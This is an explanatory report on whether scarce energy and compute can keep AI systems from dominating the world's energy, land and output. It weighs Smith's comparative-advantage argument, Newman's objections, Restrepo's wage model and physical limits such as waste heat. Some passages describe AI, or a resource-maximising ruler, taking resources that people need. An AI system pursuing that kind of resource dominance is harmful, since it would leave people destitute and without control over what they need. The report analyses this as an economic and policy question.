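# Whether energy and compute limits can keep AI systems from dominating resources over the long run

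## What the question asks and the quantities it turns on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised chips, which companies install by the hundred thousand in data centres. Developers use the chips first to train a model on large amounts of data, from which it learns patterns, and then to run the trained model each time a person or program sends it a request. Both steps use a lot of electricity.

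Chips and electricity are both scarce in 2026. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes AI companies that could not get enough grid connections and turned to generating power on site, typically from natural gas. In *What Happens If AI Hits An Energy Wall?*, the economist Paul Krugman called the gap between data centres' expected electricity use and likely generating capacity a threat to the whole economy.

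The question is whether scarce chips and power would protect people permanently or only for a time if AI systems could do all, or nearly all, of the work that people do now. Such systems might also take most of the world's energy, land and output. Scarcity is one possible limit, because if there are never enough chips and power for AI to do everything, something may always be left for people. But shortages ordinarily end, because people build more of what is scarce and valuable.

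### Three meanings of "limit"

People who say that energy or chips will "limit" AI can mean different things. They may mean a cap on how fast AI can grow, since factories and power lines take years to build. They may mean high prices, which make each additional data centre less attractive. Or they may mean a ceiling on AI's total use that no amount of time or money can raise.

A small calculation separates them. Suppose people use 20 terawatts of power (TW, trillions of watts) and AI uses 0.03 TW, which is roughly how things stood at the end of 2025. Let human use grow at a continuous rate g per year and AI's use at a rate r. After t years people use 20 × e^(gt) and AI uses 0.03 × e^(rt). The two are equal when

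t = ln(20 / 0.03) / (r − g) = 6.5 / (r − g).

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) reports that world energy use has grown by an average of close to 2% a year since 1964, and g is set at 2% here. The paper sets r at 15% a year, based on figures for data centres of all kinds. At these rates, AI draws level with people after 50 years. If slow construction holds r down to 5%, it takes about 217 years. According to Ostrovsky, data-centre power needs have lately been doubling about once a year, and at that pace AI would draw level in under ten years. AI draws level in all three cases, and a lower r only delays it.

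The one exception is that the formula gives no date if r never rises above g, because AI's use then never gains on human use. A cap on the growth rate can therefore protect people permanently, but only if it is very tight and never lifted. If a cap holds AI's growth to 2% a year for fifty years and growth then rises to 15%, AI's use matches human use fifty years after the cap ends.

A high price is an even weaker constraint. It lowers r while additional computation is worth less than it costs, but it also encourages suppliers to build more, which tends to bring the price back down. The price of power may not constrain AI operators much. Ostrovsky notes that energy costs are small beside hardware costs, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford to run them. A high price also reserves no resources for people, who have to pay it too and may be the ones who drop out of the market.

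A hard ceiling on AI's energy use can keep it below people's use, but only if the ceiling is low and applies to AI in particular. If AI can never draw more than 5 TW, people's 20 TW stays the larger amount whatever happens to r. The sunlight that reaches Earth limits solar power to about 174,000 TW, but AI could stay well under that limit while using thousands of times as much energy as people do. If people and AI share a limit, then once they reach it, AI's use can grow only by taking energy from people.

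Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that computing power is a constraint specific to AI, because human brains and muscles do not need any, whereas people and AI both need energy. Economists call a resource rivalrous when one party's use of it leaves less for another. Electricity, fuel and land are rivalrous between people and AI. AI chips are much less so, because people do not need them for food or shelter, although the factories that make them use power and land, which are rivalrous.

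### Dominance, share and amount

In this report, resource dominance means that AI systems, or activity run by and for them, use or control most of the world's energy, land and output. AI systems can use resources that people control. For example, a data centre that answers people's questions uses energy on their behalf, and people control that energy if they own the data centre and can switch it off. Smith assumes in his argument that people own the AI and receive its profits, but he says this might one day stop being true.

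It also matters whether people end up with a smaller share of resources or a smaller amount. Suppose human energy use doubles from 20 to 40 TW while total use, most of it by AI, reaches 40,000 TW. AI would be dominant by any reasonable definition, and people's share would have fallen from nearly everything to 0.1%, but they would have twice as much energy as before.

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out a case of this kind for wages. His model starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do every kind of human work with enough computation. Once computation is plentiful, nobody will pay a worker more than it would cost to have a computer do the same job. Each worker's contribution is then worth at most a fixed amount of computation, while the total keeps growing. Call the computation needed to replicate all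 human workers H and the total available from machines Q. Labour's share of national income cannot exceed

H / (Q + H).

Restrepo estimates H as billions of people times 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second, and cites a speculative estimate that Q could one day reach 10^54. With those numbers, labour's share would be below one part in 10^26, which is effectively zero.

Yet in the same model, total wages never fall below what workers earned before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. A competitive economy already arranges work in the most productive way, so moving workers into that zone cannot raise output, and they must be earning at least as much outside it. Some individual workers may still lose.

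The proof also assumes, as Restrepo states, that only computation and human skill are scarce. If the zone needs farmland and fuel, it has to compete for them with the AI economy outside, and the proof fails. He thinks the damage would be contained, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. So people's share of resources can shrink toward zero while the amount they have grows, but whether that amount does grow depends heavily on how much they must compete with AI for resources such as land and energy.

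### From a brain to the Sun

Power is a rate, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so one watt for one second is one joule. Statistics on world energy usually come in exajoules (EJ, 10^18 joules) per year, and dividing by the 31.6 million seconds in a year converts them to watts. Nachtrieb and Smith start from a world total of 633 EJ a year, or 20 TW. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) reports a newer International Energy Agency (IEA) figure of 655 EJ for 2025, or just under 21 TW, but the difference is too small to matter here.

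| Quantity | Power | Doublings from AI's level at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain | about 20 W | |
| A human body | about 100 W | |
| World energy use per person | about 2,500 W | |
| All AI data centres, end of 2025 | about 30 GW (0.03 TW) | 0 |
| World electricity use, 2025 | about 3.3 TW | 6.8 |
| World energy use | about 20 TW | 9.4 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | about 174,000 TW | 22.5 |
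| Total output of the Sun | about 3.8 × 10^26 W | 53.5 |

The figure for the body comes from *But won’t we run out of data*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That figure includes physical activity; a body at rest needs 60 to 80 W. World energy use per person is about 25 times what the body burns because it includes heating, transport, industry and losses in power stations.

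Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, published the 30 GW estimate (a gigawatt is a billion watts) in January 2026. It took the number of each type of chip sold by the five largest makers, multiplied it by that chip's maximum rated power, and multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other overheads. The figure assumes that all the chips run at full power at once, so actual consumption is lower. It equals 0.15% of world energy use and just under 1% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity that the world used in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*.

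The two solar figures are converted from Nachtrieb and Smith. About 30% of the sunlight that reaches Earth reflects back into space, and much of the rest falls on ocean, so 174,000 TW is far more than anyone could collect. Nuclear power does not depend on sunlight and could add to the total, up to whatever limit waste heat sets. The Sun's whole output is about two billion times what Earth intercepts. The last column of the table shows how quickly steady doubling would close gaps of this size. Growing from the sunlight Earth intercepts to the Sun's whole output takes 31 doublings, a little over three times as many as growing from the energy use of today's AI data centres to that of the whole world.

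### Compute, and how much of it matches a brain

Compute is the capacity to carry out calculations, and its usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer stores in a form of scientific notation. Training a leading model takes around 10^26 FLOP. Ostrovsky calculates that if everyone on Earth did one per second, this would take about 400 million years. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s. Dividing that speed by the power the chip draws gives FLOP/J, the number of operations it performs per joule of energy.

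Two of Epoch AI's estimates give a rough value for the present. Its *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) estimates that the chips sold through 2025 are equivalent to 20.2 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip rated at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s on low-precision numbers. Their combined rated speed is about 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Dividing this by 30 GW, which includes cooling and other overheads, gives about 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP/J. This is an overestimate, because chips in real use fall short of their rated speed.

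To compare machines with people one also needs to know how much compute would do the work of a brain. The estimate that most writers on this subject lean on is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and approached the problem in four ways:

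- estimate the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do;
- take a part of the brain whose function computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole;
- use the brain's energy budget and the Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing one bit of information must dissipate, to set an upper bound;
- infer computation from the amount of communication inside the brain, which he discusses only briefly.

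He gives most weight to the mechanistic approach, which points to a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He concludes that it is more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and he puts the chance that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

Any comparison of the energy used by machine and human workers depends on this estimate, and its range is wide enough to change the answer. The table below uses the 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP/J and 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s calculated above.

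| FLOP/s assumed to match a brain | Power needed per brain-equivalent | Brain-equivalents in all AI chips sold through 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 7.5 W | 4 billion |
| 10^15 | 750 W | 40 million |
| 10^17 | 75,000 W | 400,000 |
| 10^21 | 750 million W | 40 |

On the lowest assumption, a machine already needs less power than the 20 W brain it matches. At the central figure, it needs more power than seven human bodies, but less than a third of the average person's share of total energy use. At 10^17, it needs as much as thirty people's share, and at 10^21, it needs the whole output of a large power station.

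Carlsmith asks readers not to put too much weight on his numbers. His training is in philosophy, neuroscientists have no agreed answer, and he suspects that the experts willing to talk to him leaned towards low figures. He also sets aside memory and the speed at which data moves around a machine, which often limit computers more than FLOP/s do. Most importantly, 10^15 FLOP/s is enough only with the right software, and training that software takes far more compute than running it afterwards. One image-recognition system he mentions needed about a billion times as much computation to train as it needs to classify a picture. The table therefore shows what it would take to run brain-matching software on present hardware if someone had it, and does not count artificial workers.

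### Four answers

Some economists hold that compute will always be scarce relative to its possible uses, so humans will always have well-paid work. Smith defends this as a possibility, provided that data centres do not take the energy and land people need. Others argue from physics that limits on energy, materials and heat will stop the growth. Many who fear losing control of AI think such limits will delay its dominance but not prevent it. Some hold that there is enough energy for AI and people to prosper together.

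## The view that scarce compute will always leave people a place

### Smith's argument

Smith's essay, first published in March 2024, claims that well-paid work for everyone is possible, perhaps even likely, however good AI becomes. Most readers took this as a promise, so he reposted the essay in 2026 with a new introduction. He accepts that AI may one day do every conceivable task better than any person, so his argument does not rely on some human talent that machines will never match.

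He builds on comparative advantage, an idea economists first used to explain trade between countries. A producer has an absolute advantage in a task if it does the task better than others. The opportunity cost of doing the task is the value of the best alternative the producer gives up, and the producer has a comparative advantage if its opportunity cost is lower than others'. Someone can therefore be worse than everyone else at everything and still have a comparative advantage in something.

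A May 2026 article on the economics site Econlib illustrates comparative advantage, which it credits David Ricardo with formalising in 1817, using a weaver's workshop in nineteenth-century Lancashire. The master could wind bobbins better than his apprentice, but every hour he spent winding took an hour from the loom, where only he could keep up the pace that merchants demanded, so the apprentice wound the bobbins. The apprentice's job depended on the master's hours being limited, and a master who could copy himself at no cost would not have needed help.

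Smith argues that compute limits AI as the working day limits a skilled worker. However fast companies build data centres, the world has a finite amount of compute at any moment, and its owners have to choose what to use it for. His example has one unit of compute and one human doctor. In an hour, the unit produces $1,000 of value as an AI doctor or $2,000 as an AI electrical engineer, while the human produces $200 as a doctor. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, the total is $2,200. If they swap, the total is $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can produce as an engineer, which would have to exceed $1,200 to make the swap worthwhile. The human therefore gets the medical work, although the AI is five times better at it.

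Some readers objected that compute will become too cheap for this argument to hold. Smith answers that a low production cost does not mean a low opportunity cost. More compute makes society richer, a richer society spends more, and the spending raises the value of AI's best uses. Using a unit of compute as a doctor still means giving up whatever it would have earned elsewhere, and he holds that no amount of abundance brings that opportunity cost to zero. The same wealth would raise pay for the work that people still do. If output per person reached $10 million, he writes, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut.

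The argument fails if AI's owners can turn energy directly into more compute, because people need energy too. Smith doubts the conversion is that simple. He cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, which means it rises about a thousandfold in forty years. Energy prices have changed little, so he infers that something else makes compute expensive, and that nobody could divert those other inputs to feeding or housing people.

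Rock's law is weak support for this view because it describes the cost of a chip factory, not the cost of the compute its chips provide. Compute has become far more plentiful even as factories have become more expensive. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computing capacity grew from about 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP/s between 1980 and 2007 and has since reached 10^21.

### What the work would pay

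Comparative advantage explains who does which task, but not how much the task pays. As Zhu (2026) writes in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, comparative advantage "determines allocation, not price".

Smith's example shows the difference. The doctor does a fifth of what a unit of compute would do in her job, so nobody will pay more for an hour of her work than a fifth of the price of a unit. While a unit is worth $2,000 in engineering, that limit is $400, which doesn't affect her because she produces only $200. Suppose compute then becomes so plentiful that it does all the most valuable engineering and is also used to treat patients, until one more unit adds only $500 of value in either job. Her hour is now worth at most $100. If the value of an extra unit falls to $50, her hour is worth at most $10. She still has a comparative advantage in medicine, because the AI's skills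 relative to hers have not changed.

Restrepo's model makes this general. He gives every kind of useful work a compute requirement, which is the amount of computation a machine needs to match one unit of human effort. He also divides work into two classes:

- Bottleneck work has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. His examples include feeding people, producing energy and advancing science.
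- Supplementary work can stay the same size while the rest of the economy grows, without becoming extremely expensive. He suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support and possibly academic economics.

Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory, although the theory seems to suggest that AI should do some jobs and leave others to people. Restrepo explains why with an example of two goods in *We Wont Be Missed*, a set of slides on the same model. If AI makes only bread and people make only wine, the supply of bread grows with compute while the supply of wine stays fixed. Before long, another bottle is worth far more than another loaf, so it becomes worthwhile to use compute for wine as well. In Ricardo's theory, a trading partner that is large enough makes both goods and sets their relative price.

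The relation between machines and workers then changes. In an ordinary economy machines need people, so more machines make each worker more productive and push wages up. When machines can do all the essential work without people, their output and the workers' output simply add together. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output approaches

Y = A × (Q + H).

Q and H are machine compute and its human equivalent, as in the formula for labour's share, and A is the output that one unit of compute produces. The formula is linear, so doubling Q and H doubles output. One more worker adds as much as the compute that would replace that worker, and in a competitive market employers pay that amount:

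wage = A × compute needed to replace the worker.

People in supplementary jobs that employers have not automated earn less than this formula gives. If they earned more than that, employers would save money by automating their jobs. Restrepo therefore expects such jobs to offer stable work without rising pay.

Labour's share of income falls towards zero because Q keeps growing and H does not. This is compatible with Smith's forecast, because everyone could have a well-paid job while the owners of compute received nearly all income and used it to buy most of the world's energy and land.

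The model also supports Smith's claim that abundance alone never removes opportunity cost, at least if compute is the scarce input during the transition to AGI. In that version, the price of compute, A, falls steadily but levels off above zero, so the opportunity cost neither disappears nor rises without limit. Total wages rise meanwhile, although individual workers lose income for a time as machines take over some of their tasks. In an extension where AI also does scientific research, better technology raises the output of every unit of compute, and the formula then implies rising wages too.

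These results assume that the compute needed to replace a worker eventually settles at a fixed amount. If developers keep finding ways to do an hour's work with less compute, the wage can keep falling.

### The ceiling at current prices

Zhu writes the limit in a form that allows a calculation from market prices:

wage ≤ λ × k × r.

Here r is the price of renting a chip for an hour, k is the number of chip-hours an AI needs for one hour of its own work, and λ is the number of AI hours that match one human hour. If an AI and a human produce the same amount in an hour, λ is 1, and the ceiling is the cost of the compute for one hour of AI work.

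The ceiling on what people can charge applies only where AI can fully replace them. Someone who takes legal responsibility for a decision, or whom clients want to meet in person, can charge more.

In mid-October 2026 the Nvidia H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Zhu estimates k at 0.05 H100-hours for a small model on a narrow task and at about 1 for a leading model that does the work of a senior professional. Another way to set k is to divide Carlsmith's estimates of the compute that matches a brain by the H100's rated speed, about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which gives the number of chips that would replace one brain.

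| Basis for the estimate | H100-hours per hour of human work | Wage ceiling at $2.74 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, small model on a narrow task | 0.05 | $0.14 |
| Zhu, leading model | 1 | $2.74 |
| Brain matched by 10^13 FLOP/s | 0.005 | $0.01 |
| Brain matched by 10^15 FLOP/s | 0.5 | $1.40 |
| Brain matched by 10^17 FLOP/s | 50 | $140 |

The small-model ceiling is about $1.10 for an eight-hour day, which almost nobody could live on. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the ceiling is higher than most people's pay today, so it would not yet affect them. Zhu's figure for a leading model is close to the one from Carlsmith's central estimate, but this is weak confirmation because both are rough. The earlier caveats about software and rated speed also apply to the brain figures.

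Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* describes a call-centre consultancy that used Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, to write software. In 27 days in September 2026, the firm accepted 5,610 changes to its code. Its subscriptions for the month cost about $5,500, or roughly $1 per change. At Anthropic's list prices, the same use would have cost about $140,000, or $25 per change. If a programmer needed an hour for an average change, the most that programmer could earn would be somewhere between $1 and $25 an hour, depending on how much of the real cost the subscriptions cover.

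### Newman's objection

These ceilings would be less of a worry if compute stayed expensive, but the blogger Steve Newman argues that it will not. His *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith's essay, first raises two practical problems. Explaining a job to a person may take longer than having an AI do it. Jobs may also change faster than people can retrain, which Smith also acknowledges.

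Workers also use valuable inputs, such as vehicles and materials, and AI may get more out of the same inputs. Suppose a human driver delivers $30 worth of parcels in an hour but causes an average of $40 in damage through accidents. The work loses an average of $10 an hour, so no employer would take the driver on for free, even if using AI instead had a high opportunity cost.

Newman's main objection in *Conversation with Noah Smith*, which reproduces their emails from March 2024, is about the long run. He asks Smith to imagine a ler of the planet who cares only about material wealth, and asks why this ruler would spend resources on supporting people when the same resources could build more fabs, solar panels and robots. Newman agrees that compute is limited at any given time, because nobody can turn a field into a chip factory overnight. Over a longer period, though, a farm robot can clear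 land for a fab, and a field can hold solar panels. Employing people then means giving up the extra AI that their food, housing and electricity could have helped to build.

Smith replied that comparative advantage requires some limit on how much compute anyone can build. He wrote that he did not know whether the limit would last and that it depended on technology. Newman also questioned Rock's law, suggesting that if the next generation of fabs became too expensive, companies could keep building the previous generation. Smith agreed. This leaves little of the original support for a permanent limit, since a company with enough energy and materials could always add compute by building more fabs of the older generation.

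Energy is only a small part of what compute costs now. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including cooling and other overheads. If electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to 15 cents of the $2.74 hourly rental price. Most of the rest pays for chips, buildings and profit, which supports Smith's view of the present. But if robots directed by AI eventually make the chips and construct the buildings, most of those costs will be for energy, land and materials.

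In the extreme case where energy is the only cost left, an hour of human work can earn no more than the cost of the energy a machine would use to do it. At Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's compute, and with the chips sold through 2025, the machine needs 750 W. Eight hours of work could earn at most enough to buy 6 kWh. World energy use averages about 60 kWh per person per day, and a human body burns about 2.4 kWh per day. If matching the brain takes a hundred times less compute than that estimate, the day's pay buys at most 0.06 kWh, a fortieth of what the body burns, and if it takes a hundred times more, the limit is 600 kWh, ten times the present average use.

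Comparative advantage gives people some useful work in all three cases, but in the lowest case their pay would not buy enough food to live on. Better chips would lower all three figures.

### Horses, owners and voters

Smith discusses the decline of horses, the historical case that worries people most. When motor vehicles arrived, horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, yet their numbers collapsed. He points out that the main problem was the scarcity of urban land for stables and of the human time that horses needed, rather than food, which became cheaper over time. Land and human time became more valuable in other uses, and a horse's work was no longer worth the cost of keeping it.

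Unlike horses, people can own property such as land and benefit when it rises in value. Restrepo makes a related point in response to the worry that AGI will compete for scarce inputs. He argues that even if wages fall, the sum of wages and the returns to land and other scarce inputs would still rise, and that people own those inputs just as they own their labour. The reasoning is the same as for the zone without AGI, except that the people who move there also take their share of the land.

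Income from property can support people as a group, but it does not help someone who owns nothing. A tenant farmer whose wage has a ceiling may have to compete with a solar company for a field, and the landlord receives the higher rent. Property therefore protects people broadly only if enough of them own some or if governments share out the income from it.

People can also vote, and Smith expects most governments to restrict or tax AI before they let their populations starve. Newman replies that this is a different kind of argument, in which people's safety depends on politics because economics no longer guarantees them a place.

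In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less confident than Restrepo that workers will gain. They warn that inequality between workers and the owners of AI could give those owners overwhelming political power. Workers might then be paid less than the value of what they produce, whereas Restrepo assumes that a competitive market pays them its full value.

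Restrepo's own conclusion adds to this concern. He writes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in an economy run by AGI, nobody would miss them. Workers would then have little to gain from striking and would have to rely much more on voting.

### How quickly AI labour can expand

Smith's view is strongest over the years or decades that it takes to expand the supply of compute. Zhu explains that the supply of AI workers is limited even though anyone can copy an AI program at almost no cost. Each running copy needs compute, so the supply of AI labour can grow only as fast as the supply of chips, electricity, water and land for data centres.

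Economists measure this with the supply elasticity, which is how strongly the quantity produced responds to price. If the elasticity of compute is 0.5, its price has to quadruple before suppliers produce twice as much. If it is 5, a 15% rise is enough. Zhu considers the supply fairly inelastic in the short run and only moderately elastic in the long run.

Chip rental prices in 2026 fit the short-run part of this view. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% increase in H100 rental prices by April, as demand from AI companies exceeded supply. Later in the year, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cited figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing a 35% rise since January. Even six-year-old chips cost more to rent than at the start of the year, although chips normally lose value as they age.

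Higher compute rents raise the wage ceiling in proportion, so shortages protect workers for a time. But efficiency gains lower the ceiling. If rents rise by 35% in a year while the compute needed for a task halves, the ceiling still falls by about a third. Zhu expects it to keep falling unless hardware bottlenecks or a halt in model improvement stop it.

Thompson and colleagues give two reasons why the decline could be slow: improvements in computing power per dollar have slowed, and automation often costs more than it saves. They cite a 2024 study which estimated that human labour would remain cost-effective for decades in tasks that computer-vision systems could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

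They also suggest that compute might stop growing altogether, because more of it might eventually not be worth its cost. Labour's share of income would then not fall to zero, so people would keep a lasting place in the economy, though perhaps a small one. If compute stopped at ten times the amount needed to replicate all human workers, labour could receive up to one eleventh of income, or about 9%.

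They also object that the results of Restrepo's model hold only if AI replaces materials, space and energy as well as human work. Otherwise, a shortage of rare earth minerals could hold back growth however capable AI became.

Whether this point helps or hurts Smith's case depends on which input runs short. If AI runs short of a mineral that only chip-makers need, its growth slows and the price of food is unaffected. A shortage of energy or land also slows AI, but it raises the price people pay for those resources too. A limit on AI protects people's living standards only if AI cannot get around it by buying up what people need.

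### A limit that may need a law

By the end of their exchange, Newman and Smith agreed that people would be safe if something limited the growth of AI or if governments shared out wealth. A natural limit, or an artificial one such as a cap on the energy that data centres use, would leave people plenty of work. If governments instead shared out wealth, for instance by nationalising natural resources and paying the proceeds to citizens, people would not need jobs.

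Without any of these measures, many people could become destitute. Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced every human skill. Newman said he did not expect a serious natural limit.

Smith now gives the artificial limit much more prominence. In the introduction to the 2026 repost, he names a shortage of compute and restrictions on data centres' use of energy and land as two constraints that could apply to AI alone. He says both ultimately amount to a restriction on data centres. He presents the essay as a case for laws that would stop AI from taking too much of the energy and land people need, though perhaps not for a fixed cap.

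A legal limit on compute would also support wages, because scarcer compute costs more to rent. A tax on compute would do the same, and Zhu notes that if it raises the rental price, the wage ceiling rises in proportion. Both measures would hold back output, which in Restrepo's model grows only as fast as compute does.

In *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* (August 2026), Smith wrote that the fundamental danger is that AI will outcompete people for scarce natural resources, and he proposed two ways to prevent it. Governments could redistribute income from AI so that people can still afford what they need, or they could reserve enough natural resources for human use. Neither measure depends on what human work is worth. He favours limiting AI's use of physical resources in the long run but opposes a sudden ban on new data centres, because he regards their construction as the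 main source of American growth and expects that many people would lose their jobs and savings under a ban.

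## The view that energy, materials and heat will stop the growth

Smith's proposals assume that AI would keep taking more energy and land unless a law stopped it. Other writers, many of them physicists or ecological economists, expect physical limits to stop it. They argue that an economy is a physical process that uses fuel and ore and gives off heat, so it cannot grow forever on one planet, however capable its machines become.

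### What growth models leave out

Economics textbooks usually explain output with a formula such as

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α).

K is capital, such as machines and buildings, L is labour, A is technology, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much capital matters. The formula does not include energy or minerals. If A can rise without limit, so can output. According to *Econophysics* (2011), mainstream economics holds that growth has no limit in principle as long as new ideas keep arriving. Restrepo's simplest case also allows unlimited growth, because output is proportional to compute and its formula puts no limit on compute.

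The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen argued in the 1970s that every economic process turns concentrated, useful resources into dispersed waste, and that no amount of money can change this. Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr later found that economic growth in the twentieth century closely followed the supply of useful work, meaning the part of energy that moves, heats or lights something. This is weaker evidence for an energy limit than it may seem, because economic growth also increases demand for energy.

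Limits on materials often turn out to be limits on energy. As miners exhaust the richest copper ore, they have to dig up and crush more rock for each tonne of metal. With enough energy, they can work poorer ore, and scrap can be recycled because using copper does not destroy it. The supply of metals could still slow a very large solar build-out, but over the long run most of the argument is about energy and the heat produced by using it.

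*Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) estimates how large the whole economy can get on Earth. It allows 7 °C of total warming, assigns 2 to 5 °C to greenhouse gases, and leaves the rest for the heat that energy use releases. It then extrapolates the historical link between economic output and energy use, and concludes that heat will limit the economy unless output largely stops depending on energy. Growth beyond that limit would have to take place in space.

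Economic output may well become less tied to energy use. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that faster economic growth due to AI would raise world energy demand by only 1% to 4% in 2035, because the gains would fall mostly in office-based services and rich countries. But energy use still has a ceiling, so the energy AI uses cannot grow exponentially forever, whatever happens to the value of its output.

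### How exponential growth shortens the time to a limit

Nachtrieb and Smith work out how long such growth could last. They start from the exponential formula used earlier to compare AI with people:

D(t) = D(0) × e^(rt).

D(0) is energy use today and r is its growth rate. If M is the most energy that a source can supply each year, demand reaches it after

t = k / r, where k = ln(M / D(0)).

The logarithm appears because demand grows exponentially. Doubling the limit adds only 0.69 to k, which delays the date by one doubling time. Raising the limit tenfold adds 2.3, or about 15 years if demand grows at 15% a year. Large errors in the limit therefore make little difference to the date, whereas halving the growth rate r doubles the wait.

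Sunlight arrives at a fixed rate, so the formula applies to it directly. Fuel is a stock, and for a stock what counts is everything used so far. If the stock is R, the formula becomes

k = ln(r × R / D(0) + 1).

The largest stock is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that future fusion reactors could burn. A cubic metre of seawater contains 33 grams of it. Nachtrieb and Smith multiply this by the volume of the oceans and the energy fusion would release per gram, and get 1.58 × 10^13 EJ, more than twenty million times the energy in all remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium. That would last 25 billion years at the present rate of energy use, but 147 years if use grew by 15% a year.

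The table gives their k values and the resulting times. The 2% column assumes growth close to the historical rate for world energy use.

| Limit | k | Years at 2% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 9.1 | 453 | 60 |
| Waste heat brings Earth's surface to 100 °C | 10.0 | 500 | 67 |
| Ocean deuterium runs out | 20 to 22 | 1,000 | 147 |
| Total output of the Sun | 30.6 | 1,530 | 204 |

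After that, growth would require the energy of other stars. At 15% a year, the frontier would be 20 light years from the Sun after about 237 years, and would then have to move faster than light to sustain that rate.

Nachtrieb works at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and his co-author Steven Smith works at the rocket company Blue Origin. They call solar collection in space "the obvious next step" if AI-driven growth continues, and Blue Origin would profit from that step because it sells rocket launches. Their arithmetic is easy to check, though, and most of it holds. The waste-heat figure is a small exception. A k of 10.0 requires a starting temperature of about 255 kelvin (−18 °C), which Earth would have without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual average of 288 kelvin (15 °C) gives a k of 9.3, or 62 years.

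### The wrong starting point

A larger problem is that the 67-year figure comes from applying a growth rate for data centres to all of the world's energy use. The starting total of 633 EJ includes energy for cars, steelworks and home heating, and none of these uses is growing at close to 15% a year.

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, which is 1.5 EJ. Growing from there to 633 EJ takes

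ln(633 / 1.5) / 0.15 = 40 years.

The waste-heat limit then arrives after about 107 years instead of 67. All other human energy use barely changes this date, because at 2% growth it would still be a tiny part of the total.

Nachtrieb and Smith use separate growth rates in a computer simulation, 2% for most energy use and 15% for AI. In it, solar panels cover the terrestrial surface by about 2100, and fusion meets rising demand until the deuterium runs out in 2200. This cannot happen according to their own account of waste heat, because by 2200 AI alone would be using more than ten thousand times as much energy as it takes to boil the planet.

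They also write that AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, but the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* gives that figure for all data centres, including those that store email and stream films. Data centres' electricity use had grown by 12% a year over the previous five years, and the IEA projects growth of 15% a year from 2024 to 2030. AI's use is smaller but is growing faster. The IEA projects that electricity use by servers with specialised chips will grow by 30% a year to 2030, mostly because of AI. In 2025, electricity use rose by 17% in data centres as a whole and by 50% in those built for AI.

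These two corrections have opposite effects. If AI started from the 0.03 TW that Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025 and grew by 30% every year, the surface would reach boiling point after about 63 years, close to the original figure. But nobody has grounds for assuming that such a rate would last six decades. Even in the fastest of the IEA's 2025 scenarios, data centres use a little over 1,700 TWh in 2035, which means average growth of about 14% a year from 2024. In the slowest, use levels off at around 700 TWh, and average growth is about 5%. In its 2026 update, the agency adds that use after 2030 could be higher than it had expected.

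Nachtrieb and Smith calculate the date on which a chosen growth rate would become impossible. They do not forecast that growth will last until then, and they list several things that might slow AI first, including more expensive electricity, more efficient computing and a shortage of human-written text for training.

### How much heat people can bear

Almost all the energy people or machines use ends up as heat. Earth can shed heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more when it is warmer. If an energy source adds heat that would not otherwise have been there, the planet warms until it radiates the extra amount away.

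*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post on the paper, points out that Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before its surface reached 100 °C, so the boiling point of water is a poor limit to use. A more useful test is what happens if added heat equals 1% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs.

Earth absorbs about 70% of the 174,000 TW of sunlight that reaches it, so 1% of the absorbed amount is roughly 1,200 TW, or sixty times present world energy use. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, the planet would need to be only about a quarter of a percent warmer to radiate that extra 1%. At 288 kelvin, that is 0.7 degrees.

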